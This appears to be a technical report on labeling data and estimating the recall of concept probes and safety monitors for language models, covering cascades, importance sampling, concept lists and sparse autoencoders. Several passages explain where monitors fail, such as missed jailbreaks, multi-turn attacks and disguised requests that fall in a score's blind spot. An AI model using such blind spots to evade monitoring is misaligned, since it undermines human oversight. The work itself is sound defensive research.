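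Even if the errors coincide, 1,090 passages remain after the second stage, and crowdworkers could check them for about $90. Experts would cost more but would still be affordable for so few passages. Showing reviewers the model's answer also saves time. Langner and colleagues' annotators took about 50 percent longer without it, and agreement fell only slightly. However, reviewers who see the model's answer may accept it when it is plausible but wrong.

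The first stage accounts for most of the cost, and decision models could make it far cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch list the cheaper model at $0.02 per million input tokens, so asking it one question about every passage in the pool would cost $46. A probe costs even less once the developer has enough positive examples to train it.

A careful second labeler can't recover positives that the first one rejected, so the first should have a low threshold. If the first labeler caught 98 of the 100 positives by flagging 1 percent of negatives, the second would have about 100,000 passages to check. That would cost $2,800 instead of about $280, which is roughly $315 more for each of the eight additional positives.

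Discarding doubtful labels is cheaper than checking them, but it hurts the concepts with the fewest examples. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept only image labels above a calibrated confidence threshold. Some concepts then had too few examples, so they made more by pasting pieces of images that showed the concept into other images.

### The Gemini cascade

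In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues tested a related method, a cascade that uses two thresholds on a probe's score. It accepts prompts scoring below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but sending more prompts past the best setting made the results worse. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, however. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

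Rao and Callison-Burch found much smaller benefits. Their cascades saved money, but never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points when the second stage was a standard language model. The Gemini cascade may have done better because its two parts, the probe and Flash, make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4 percent of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while Flash missed 8.7 percent. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26 percent and Flash 14 percent.

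The Gemini cascade classified requests for help with cyberattacks and did not produce training labels, so it supports deferring only uncertain cases when the goal is to monitor traffic cheaply. For training labels on a rare concept, the developer should also check the cases where the first labeler is confident of a "yes". There are few of these cases, most could be wrong, and any error left in the training set trains the probe to repeat it.

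## How can missed examples be measured without labeling everything?

A search that finds 50 positives for a dangerous concept has 50 percent recall if the pool holds 100 positives, but 5 percent if it holds 1,000. Recall therefore depends on how many positives the search missed. In the 500-fold screen, the developer labeled the top 10,000 passages and left 9.99 million low-scoring ones unlabeled. Labeling the rest would cost about $10,000 per concept. Labeling a sample would cost less, but the savings depend on how well the score ranks the missed positives.

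### What a random sample of the remainder can show

Lawyers face this problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. They use the term elusion for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early reviews estimated elusion from samples of 2,399 documents, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. If 9.99 million passages are left unlabeled, 2 percentage points is about 200,000 passages. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

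Suppose the developer labels 1,000 random passages from the remainder and finds no positives. By the rule of three, up to about 30,000 could still be there, so the search's recall could be anywhere from 0.2 to 100 percent. Limiting the number missed to 50 with 95 percent confidence takes far more labels:

(3/n) × 9,990,000 = 50, so n ≈ 600,000

Even this works only if every answer is "no". If 50 positives remain, the sample will contain three on average, and finding three raises the upper limit to about 130.

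Running the check on all ten dangerous concepts takes 6 million labels, six times the budget. GPT-6 Sol could provide them for about $900 if each prompt contained ten questions. But if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 negatives, each concept will have about 600 false alarms to recheck.

Human labelers miss more positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment on a medical labeling platform where 20 percent of the unlabeled images were positive. They varied the share of positives from 20 to 50 percent among the images on which workers received feedback. They recommend adjusting this share, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating the answers afterward. A developer can also mix known positives into the passages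 and count how many the labelers miss.

A popular shortcut is to work down a ranking and stop after 50 or 200 negatives in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that this often leads to low recall or saves little work. If the 50 positives in the top 10,000 were spread evenly, a developer who stopped after 200 straight negatives would label 345 passages on average and find about two positives.

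### Weighting by the chance of selection

Sampling likely positives more often finds more of them, but the raw share of positives in the sample is then too high. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this. The developer gives every passage i a known probability π_i of entering the sample, labels the sampled passages, and adds up

estimated number of positives = Σ y_i / π_i

where y_i is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. A positive that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four.

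The estimate is correct on average. Passage i adds y_i/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π_i × y_i/π_i = y_i. If the developer chooses the probabilities badly, the estimate is more variable but still correct on average, as long as every positive had a probability above zero.

To find the best probabilities, suppose the developer draws passages one at a time, with replacement, and picks passage i with probability q_i. This is importance sampling. Each draw gives an estimate y_i/q_i of the total number of positives T, and the developer averages these estimates. The variance of one draw is

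Σ y_i² / q_i − T²

If q_i were proportional to y_i, every draw would give exactly T and the variance would be zero, but this would require already knowing the labels. Usually the developer has only an estimate r_i of the probability that passage i is positive. The average value of y_i² is then r_i, so the best choice of q_i minimizes Σ r_i/q_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ√r_i)², with equality when q_i is proportional to √r_i.

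A passage that is 100 times as likely to be positive should therefore be ten times as likely to be selected. Sampling in proportion to r_i itself favors high-scoring passages too heavily. The rare positive with a low score then gets a very large weight, which raises the sum to N × Σr_i for a pool of N passages, the same as for uniform sampling.

### Checking a thousand descriptions for $720

Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling to check descriptions of units in two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. They measured a description's accuracy with a correlation, to which each image contributes the product of the unit's standardized activation and a standardized value for the concept. They could compute the activation, and they estimated the concept value with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then drew images roughly in proportion to the size of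 the estimated product, adding a small constant so that every image could be selected.

They tested the method on five ResNet-50 units with clear concepts, such as "lizard". Nine crowdworkers judged each of 300 images. Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels, both in this test and in a simulation where the true labels were known. Choosing images by activation alone, without SigLIP, was less effective but still much better than uniform sampling.

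A second saving came from how the researchers combined the answers. Instead of taking a majority vote, they applied Bayes' rule. With the workers' error rate of 13 percent, the odds that the concept is present become

odds afterward = odds beforehand × (0.87/0.13)^(yes answers − no answers)

If SigLIP gives an image a 50 percent chance of showing a lizard, two "yes" answers raise the chance to 98 percent, but if it starts at 0.1 percent, they raise it to only 4 percent, because two mistakes are then more likely than a lizard. Taking SigLIP's estimate into account reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

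The final study covered 100 units in each model and five methods of writing descriptions, or 1,000 pairs of unit and description. Two workers judged 90 images for each pair at 0.4 cents per answer, which cost 72 cents per pair and $720 in total. The expected error in the correlation was 12 to 16 percent. Without the two savings, similar accuracy would have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much.

The thirtyfold saving may not carry over to language models or to rarer concepts. The researchers used a standard test set of 50,000 images with 50 in each class, so a concept as narrow as one class has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times that of a dangerous concept. If the odds start at 1 in 100,000 and the workers' errors are independent, the Bayesian step needs seven unanimous "yes" answers to make a positive more likely than not. And if SigLIP doesn't recognize a concept, the low starting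 odds it assigns will outweigh the "yes" answers of workers who do.

Checking only the images that most activate a unit takes less labeling, but it can't show that a description is too broad, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cats but to no other animals. Its most activating images all fit the description "pet", but they fit "animal" equally well. Finding out that "animal" is wrong requires checking images of other animals, such as bears and monkeys. Similarly, labeling only the examples a probe flags measures its precision but not its recall.

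### Dividing the remainder by score

A simple form of importance sampling divides the remainder into bands by detector score and samples each band at its own rate. Suppose the screen missed 50 positives, most of them just below the cutoff. The table shows 100,000 labels divided among the bands by Neyman allocation, which here amounts to the square-root rule.

| Band of the remainder | Passages | Missed positives | Labels | Weight of each positive found |
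|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest scores | 90,000 | 40 | 24,500 | 3.7 |
| Middle scores | 900,000 | 9 | 36,800 | 24.5 |
| Lowest scores | 9,000,000 | 1 | 38,700 | 233 |

The estimated number of missed examples has a standard error of 23, compared with 70 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 830,000 labels to reach a standard error of 23.

An equal division among the bands does almost as well, with a standard error of 24. Proportional allocation gives 90 percent of the labels to the lowest band and is no better than random sampling. But Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that proportional allocation did better than an equal division when they estimated how often GPT-5.5 answers exam questions correctly. They grouped its answers by the confidence it reported. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56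 percentage points for an equal division and 2.46 for a proportional one. Proportional allocation suits that situation because mistakes were common, at about a fifth of the answers, and a few large groups held most of the answers. For a rare concept, the developer has to sample the high scores more heavily.

The gains are also smaller when positives are common. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided test questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers varied, then sampled the groups at different rates. This saved 15 to 28 percent of the labels on four benchmarks. They also tried giving every question its own selection probability, but this did no better than random sampling. The smaller model was often confident about questions that were hard for the larger one. Those questions had low selection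 probabilities, so they received huge weights when sampled. Using one probability per group limits this problem.

### When the score has a blind spot

The three-band calculation assumes that only one positive has a very low score. Suppose instead that the developer used the earlier screen, which was built from lab protocols for making a poison. Of the 50 passages it missed, the 10 protocols are in the highest band, and the 40 dose questions and disguised requests are in the lowest.

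With the same 100,000 labels, the sample has an 84 percent chance of including none of those 40. In that case, the developer estimates that about 10 positives are missing, with a calculated standard error of about 5, and concludes that the search had a recall of 83 percent, when its true recall is 50 percent. In the other 16 percent of cases, each positive found in the lowest band adds 233 to the estimate. The estimator is still correct on average over many samples, but the developer draws only one.

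A guarantee that doesn't rely on the score needs nearly as many labels as before. Ruling out more than 50 positives in the lowest band alone takes 540,000 labels, all negative. The developer can use fewer labels only by assuming something about how quickly positives become rarer as the score falls. If positives are at least ten times rarer in the lowest band than in the other two combined, then 113,000 labels from those two bands, all negative, would limit the total number missed to 50. Graded scores therefore save labels when there is independent evidence that low scores mean fewer positives, but that relationship fails in blind spots.

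Estimates of very rare failures have the same weakness. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates such rates from a model's activations by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. In principle, this reduces the number of samples needed from about 10 million to 100,000. For jailbreaks, however, *SCARCE* corrects the result using the activation-based score's precision and recall on failures that people have already labeled, so the correction doesn't account for kinds of failure missing from those labels.

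### Recall and F-measure under extreme imbalance

Estimating recall calls for a different sampling rule from counting positives, because recall also depends on the positives that the detector caught. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, derived the best probabilities for checking software that finds matching records in two databases, such as the same product in two shops' catalogs. Their method, OASIS, mainly targets the F-measure, whose usual form combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). For recall alone, the rule becomes

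- passages without an alarm: q_i ∝ R√r_i
- passages with an alarm: q_i ∝ (1 − R)√r_i

When a detector's recall is 90 percent, one more missed positive lowers recall nine times as much as one more caught positive raises it. A passage the detector did not flag should therefore be nine times as likely to be selected for labeling as a flagged passage with the same probability of being positive.

The rule depends on R and r_i, which the developer doesn't know at the start. OASIS therefore works in a loop:

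1. Group the record pairs by similarity score, typically into 30 or more strata.
2. Use the scores to guess the share of matches in each stratum.
3. Calculate the best selection probabilities from these guesses.
4. Draw a pair, label it and update the guesses.
5. Weight each labeled pair by its uniform selection probability divided by the one actually used, then compute the F-measure from the weighted counts.

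In five collections of records, the share of matches ranged from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,400. Where matches made up about 1 in 3,000, OASIS needed up to 83 percent fewer labels for the same accuracy. Proportional stratification was barely better than random sampling. Random sampling often gave no estimate until it had used many labels, because the F-measure is undefined until the sample includes a match or predicted match. On tweets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, all the methods performed alike.

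OASIS draws a small fraction of its samples uniformly from the whole pool, so that every record pair can be selected. This guarantees that the estimate eventually approaches the true value, but the fraction was only one in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 labels would include about 100 uniform draws, far too few to find 40 positives among 9 million passages.

Some tools are designed to guarantee a minimum recall instead of estimating it. They choose the two thresholds for a cascade like Gemini's, in which an expensive model judges only the uncertain cases. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) tested such guarantees on 42 benchmarks. One tool, LOTUS, was supposed to miss its 95 percent accuracy target in at most 5 percent of runs, but it exceeded that rate on 90.5 percent of the benchmarks. Its worst result was more than 76 percentage points below the target. The causes included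 trying many thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and using approximations that fail when positives are scarce.

Checking the data repeatedly causes a similar error. A developer who checks a 95 percent interval after every batch of labels and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. Marchant and colleagues use tests that remain valid under repeated checking. In one version, the tester in effect starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that recall is below the target. If that hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so a stake of 20 is good evidence against it whenever it occurs. Their method, which also uses importance sampling, met its guarantee on all 42 benchmarks and needed up to 5.1 times fewer labels than the only other method that did. But the guarantee is relative to the expensive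 model, so a positive that this model fails to recognize doesn't count as missed.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Active testing chooses test examples one at a time, favoring those expected to affect the result most, and corrects for the uneven selection with weights. Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions in another way. A model labels everything, an expert labels a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the model is:

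estimate = average model answer + average of (expert answer − model answer) in the sample

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) applied this method to 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts had judged 52.5 percent of them risky, while a language model judged 65.5 percent risky. Correcting the model's estimates with 100 expert labels made them as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. Intervals calculated from the model's answers alone were narrow but usually missed the true value.

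The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the model's answers and the experts'. If n* expert labels would be enough without a model, even unlimited model answers can't reduce the number below

n* × (1 − ρ²)

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example with ρ² = 0.7, in which 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 model ratings match 200 human ratings alone. The 65 human ratings are close to the minimum of 60.

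For a rare concept, ρ² is roughly recall times precision. The cheap labeler from the two-stage example has a ρ² of about 0.81 for a common concept, so it would save four-fifths of the expert labels. For a dangerous concept, its ρ² is only 0.008, and it would save less than 1 percent. If the two labelers' errors are unrelated, having the second recheck every "yes" from the first raises ρ² for the dangerous concept to 0.85. The number of labels needed to estimate the concept's prevalence to within 20 percent then falls from 2.5 million to about 375,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 14 positives that the two stages miss.

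Another approach estimates the labeler's error rates and solves for the true prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This method becomes unreliable when nearly all the flags are false. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent and the developer underestimates it by a hundredth of its value, the estimated prevalence of a dangerous concept more than doubles. Even when positives are common, the method often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges of one another and found that a judge would have reduced that number in only 6 of 56 pairs for text questions, and in none for questions with images. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human labels. A version that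 treats confident and unconfident answers separately reduced the mean squared error by up to 30 percent, though it introduced some bias.

Active testing and prediction-powered inference can also be combined. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) sample examples in proportion to the expected size of the correction rather than the loss itself, so experts mostly label examples where the model is likely to be wrong. The method gave more accurate estimates than earlier ones on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables.

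*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work on active testing offered no way to judge the accuracy of a single run, and proposes resampling the labels already collected. Resampling can't reveal positives that the original sample missed, because if the labels from the lowest band are all negative, they will be negative in every resample too.

### How many labels to reserve

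Precision takes the fewest labels to check. Labeling 100 randomly chosen alarms per concept measures it with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. For all 1,000 concepts, that takes 100,000 labels, a tenth of the budget.

Measuring recall takes more labels, even for a common concept. Suppose a detector catches 80,000 of 100,000 positives, and 15,000 of the missed ones are among the 200,000 passages that rank just below the cutoff. If the labels are divided optimally between those passages and the rest, about 3,000 are enough to measure recall to within 4 points. Repeating this for all 900 common concepts would take 2.7 million labels. The developer can instead check a random sample of 50 concepts with 150,000 labels. If 40 of the 50 detectors reach the required recall, coverage among the common concepts is about 80 percent, with a standard error of roughly 6 points.

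The two checks use a quarter of the budget. For each dangerous concept, the developer can also set aside 20 of the 50 known positives before training, which requires no extra labels. If recall is 80 percent, this measures it with a standard error of 9 points, but only for the forms that the search found. Labeling another 10,000 random passages per concept from the remainder would show only that fewer than about 3,000 positives remain. Those labels would be more useful in new searches with different seeds.

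The amount to reserve also depends on the method. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum for their standard intervals. Marchant and colleagues keep labeling until the next batch would cost more than it is likely to save in the rest of the task. This rule is sensible when better thresholds mainly save money, but poor for a monitor that might miss a nerve agent, unless the developer also counts the harm of a miss.

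Testing the probe on passages collected for training can't replace these checks, even if the developer keeps the test passages out of training so the probe can't memorize them. The concept appears in 1 in 200 of the top 10,000 passages, a much higher rate than in the whole pool. A probe with 80 percent recall that flags one negative in 1,000 therefore has a precision of about 80 percent on those passages but 0.8 percent on the whole pool. Measured recall can also be too high, as in the poison example.

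Weights can correct for this only if every positive had some chance of selection. A developer who labels only the 10,000 highest-scoring passages gives those a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, so no weighting can account for the positives among the rest. Drawing passages at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, avoids this problem but finds somewhat fewer positives. The developer needs to record each probability when drawing, because the scores change whenever the probe is retrained.

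## What about dangerous concepts that are not on the list?

Every method so far divides labels among concepts that somebody has already named. If a particular nerve agent is missing from the 1,000 concepts on the developer's list in the running example, it gets no labels, no search and no probe, however harmful it is. Coverage counts only listed concepts, so it won't show the omission. A probe for a neighboring concept, such as toxic chemicals, might flag the nerve agent anyway, but nobody would have tested whether it does.

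### How developers build concept lists

Developers can draw a list from ordinary text, from policies and expert knowledge, or from collections of unsafe conversations.

| Source | Example | Entries | A danger gets onto the list if |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary text | Atlas | 33,732 | enough passages mention it and its tags form a coherent cluster |
| Safety categories | List for the DICES dataset | 54 | somebody wrote a category for it |
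| Unsafe conversations | List from the BeaverTails dataset | 483 | it occurs in the data and no broader entry absorbs it |

A list drawn from ordinary text, like most of the Atlas library, reflects what people write about most. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier dictionary whose 40,000 concepts were the most frequent words in the Brown Corpus. That corpus contains American texts printed in 1961, so the dictionary can't include "ransomware".

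Experts can name a danger that has no examples in any available text, which neither of the other sources allows. But their lists cover only the dangers they think of. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, built a list of 54 concepts from the categories of three safety datasets. Of these, 34 are kinds of content, including terrorism, hacking and self-harm, and 20 describe who is targeted and how the user and the chatbot behave. The list has no entry for pathogens or chemical weapons, or for a chatbot confirming a user's delusion, which Sharma and colleagues observed in real conversations. A developer could approximate that last problem by combining "emotional or mental health crisis" with "model: encouraging the user", but would have to think of the combination first.

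For their longer list, Oesterling and colleagues started from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot questions and answers marked safe or unsafe. They asked GPT-4o to list every safety-relevant word and phrase in each text, removed near-duplicates, clustered the rest and had GPT-4o name each cluster. "Bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". The final 483 concepts include "pathogens" and "explosives and explosive devices", along with "pet care" and "music genre", but not nuclear material or nerve agents. Either the data lacked them or the clustering merged them into a concept like "chemical compounds".

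The researchers also tried the 483 concepts on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. For each set of safety labels, they fitted simple rules that marked a text as unsafe if certain concepts were present. With human labels, the rules caught 88 percent of the unsafe answers about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, but only 62 percent of the unsafe answers in WildGuardMix, which covers more kinds of harm. With labels from language models, the share also fell for four of the five models tested. Because overall accuracy changed little, Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the concepts generalize. That conclusion is weaker for a monitor, which needs to catch a high share of unsafe texts, although some of the misses may come from the simple rules or from errors in matching concepts to texts.

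Combining lists from all three sources takes little work and fills some of these gaps. The developer should also exempt severe dangers from any step that merges or discards rare entries.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A developer can estimate how much a list is missing from the concepts that turned up only once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose labelers read 200 randomly chosen passages about dangerous subjects and name the danger in each:

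| Danger | Passages |
|---|---:|
| Malware | 80 |
| Illegal drugs | 60 |
| Explosives | 35 |
| Poisons | 15 |
| Fraud | 4 |
| Six other dangers, one passage each | 6 |

If N is the number of passages and f₁ the number of dangers seen exactly once, then

chance that the next passage shows a new danger ≈ f₁ / N = 6 / 200 = 3 percent

To see why, imagine setting one of the 200 passages aside and asking whether its danger appears among the other 199. For six of the passages it doesn't, so those six would have been new if the labelers had read them last. More formally, if danger i makes up a share p_i of the passages, the expected value of f₁/N is

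Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1)

Each term is the probability that danger i was absent from the first N − 1 passages and appears in the next one.

The estimate gives the total share of passages about unseen dangers, not the number of those dangers. The 3 percent could be one danger or 300 dangers with 0.01 percent each. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so it would be the same whether the six singletons were petty scams or chemical weapons. A danger found in one of every million dangerous passages adds 0.0001 percentage points to the total, so the estimate can be close to zero even when the worst danger is missing from the list.

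The estimate also depends on how finely the labelers divide dangers. If the 15 passages about poisons concerned 15 different substances and the labelers listed each one separately, f₁ would rise to 21 and the estimate to 10.5 percent. The estimate applies only to text like the sample, so a low figure for web pages doesn't show that a list is complete for conversations with a chatbot.

For Atlas, the published counts give only an upper limit on how often a new tag appeared. Mistral's 500 million tags included 14 million distinct ones, of which about a million occurred more than 15 times. That leaves at most 13 million that occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next tag was new was at most 2.6 percent (13 million divided by 500 million). With about 11 tags per passage, that is up to three new tags in every ten passages. Many of them would be new phrases for old ideas, and the figure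 doesn't separate those from ideas missing from the library.

After finishing the list, the developer can test it on fresh passages about dangerous subjects. If 200 of these passages all fit existing entries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent on the share of such passages that don't.

### Finding features first and naming them afterward

Instead of starting with names, a developer can look for recurring patterns in a model's activations and work out later what they represent. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list:

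f = TopK(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the activation, f is the longer list and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK, one way to enforce sparsity, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training needs no labels and adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. Each entry of f is called a feature, and ideally each feature responds to one recognizable idea.

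Naming the features takes a second stage. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated it as follows:

1. Run the model over a large collection of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active.
3. Show them to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
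4. Give the description to a language model along with other excerpts, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and ask which ones do.

The last step is called detection scoring. A variant called fuzzing marks individual tokens and has the scoring model judge whether the marks are in the right places. The older method, simulation, has the scoring model predict the activation at every token and correlates its predictions with the true values.

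A feature's description depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations often gave precise descriptions that covered only part of what the feature responds to, while sampling evenly from weak to strong could give descriptions too vague to be useful. They settled on sampling randomly from a broad range, which covers more cases but sometimes fits the strongest ones less well. Some features are easier to describe by their effects. One made the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple pattern.

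Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing features at $200 per million, or about $26 for the 131,000 features of an autoencoder they studied for Google's Gemma 2 9B. At that price, the obstacle is finding excerpts that activate a rare feature. In counts from 2024, 30 percent of these features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, and 15 percent were never active. Many of those inactive features do activate on other text, since only 1 percent were never active on a collection closer to the autoencoder's training text.

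The researchers split the 10 million tokens into about 39,000 pieces of 256 tokens. A concept as rare as the dangerous ones in the running example would appear in 0.4 of those pieces on average, so even a perfect feature for it would have about a two-thirds chance of looking dead. Collecting 40 pieces that contain the concept would take about a billion tokens. This takes computing time rather than labels, and the running example's pool already contains 100 positives for each dangerous concept. A developer should not discard features that look dead before testing them on much more text.

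The autoencoder may also lack a feature for such a concept. Training reduces the average reconstruction error, and a feature that is useful in one of every 100,000 passages hardly changes that average. Larger autoencoders seem to learn features for rarer patterns. In a version with only 16,000 features, about 10 percent were active fewer than 200 times, compared with 30 percent in the larger one.

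### How reliable are the features and their scores?

A developer with 131,000 descriptions would want to rank them by score and review the best first. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such a ranking is repeatable. They scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

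(variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature across repeated runs)

It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time and close to 0 if the differences between features are mostly noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed between runs | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
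| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Drawing different excerpts from the same collection changed the ranking of features almost completely. For simulation and detection scores, the top ten or twenty features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as they would by chance. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so a developer who looked only at averages would not notice the change. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of excerpts explained 59 percent of the variance, while the autoencoder's design explained less than 7 percent.

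Low agreement between text collections is sometimes expected, since a feature for programming terms should score higher on code. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. The study covered only a few hundred features per condition and used 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens per collection, so larger samples might give steadier scores. Requiring ten activating excerpts per feature eliminated 51 percent of the features on Apertus-8B, and would almost certainly have eliminated a feature for a rare danger.

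Averaging detection scores over several draws can make them more repeatable. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, their repeatability would reach 0.75 after 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Simulation scores have repeatability at or below zero, so averaging them offers no clear benefit. A developer looking for dangers should therefore use scores to set aside clearly bad descriptions, and decide what to investigate by reading the descriptions.

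The features an autoencoder finds can also change from one training run to the next. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders several times on the same activations with different random starting values. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

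The cause was a single direction that carried most of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can reproduce that direction with many different combinations of features, and different runs learned different combinations. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then recurred across runs, but the rate across all features stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Two runs can therefore give a developer substantially different lists of candidates.

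Features that recur across runs are safer to rely on, but a developer who keeps only those may miss a rare danger that only one run found. Pooling the candidates from several runs is better for discovery, but it leaves more descriptions to read. None of these experiments tested whether an autoencoder finds a feature for a danger missing from an existing list.

### Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts

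Guide Labs built discovery into the model itself. Steerling-8B has 101,196 units without names, three for every named one. The model represents each token as a sum:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed units learn what the labeled concepts don't cover. Training penalizes correlation between named and unnamed units to discourage duplication. In the finished model, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed units contribute to each token.

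A developer can calculate exactly how much each unnamed unit raised or lowered the probability score of an output token, and can strengthen or suppress the unit to see what changes. This is a stronger link to the model's behavior than a sparse autoencoder provides, because these units are part of the computation. But training doesn't assign them a meaning, so the developer still has to collect passages that activate a unit, have a model describe them, and check the description, for example by importance sampling. At Paulo and colleagues' price, describing all 101,196 units would cost about $20.

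Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89 percent of the model's output scores after it learned to follow instructions. The calculation adds the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions and divides by the total including the remainder. The result is 90 percent whether the named, unnamed and remaining parts have sizes 8, 1 and 1 or sizes 1, 8 and 1. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the output a person could explain in words. The score for how well units match their names, 3.81 out of 5, covers only the named units.

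Some active unnamed units may represent listed concepts that the annotator overlooked, or fragments of several concepts, rather than new concepts. The penalty removes only linear correlation, and the measured overlap between the two parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

Adding more unnamed units might not help, since in a smaller model five per named unit worked no better than three. However, the team judged this by general performance and average measures of interpretability, which would hardly change if the extra units had captured a few rare dangers. Removing the remainder, the part of the activation that belongs to no unit, would force everything into concepts, but in a test this lowered accuracy on a sentence-completion benchmark from about 36 to 31 percent. The team kept the remainder, so a rare danger can also be represented there.

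### New concepts or better labels?

The best argument for improving known concepts is that the developer already knows they matter and that their detectors are poor. In the poison example, a search found 50 of 100 positives and missed every question about doses, so another search with new seeds can target those questions. Oesterling and colleagues chose named concepts over sparse autoencoders for a similar reason. They had a specific task and saw no point in learning everything a model represents and then picking out the small part related to safety.

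Concepts already on the list can also be unclear, and adding new ones would not fix that. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models judge the same BeaverTails answers, each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. In the DICES dataset, where 123 people rated each conversation, some raters marked a chatbot's answer as unsafe because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, while the experts marked it safe. The instructions didn't settle which rating was correct.

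The argument for labeling new concepts is that a detector improves quickly with its first few labels, and an unlisted danger has no detector. Checkervarty's probes for harmful content made half their total gain with about 11 positive examples. Further labels for a known danger usually add less than the first few, and they can't reveal a different kind of danger.

The choice between improving detection of a known danger and looking for new ones depends partly on how likely the search is to find one and how harmful it would be. Suppose 3,000 labels could either raise recall for a known danger from 50 to 60 percent or produce a detector with 50 percent recall for a new danger that is equally frequent and harmful. If q is the chance that the search finds such a danger, the expected gain is 10 points for the known danger and 50q points for the new one. Searching is better if q is above 20 percent,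 or above 2 percent if the new danger would be ten times as harmful.

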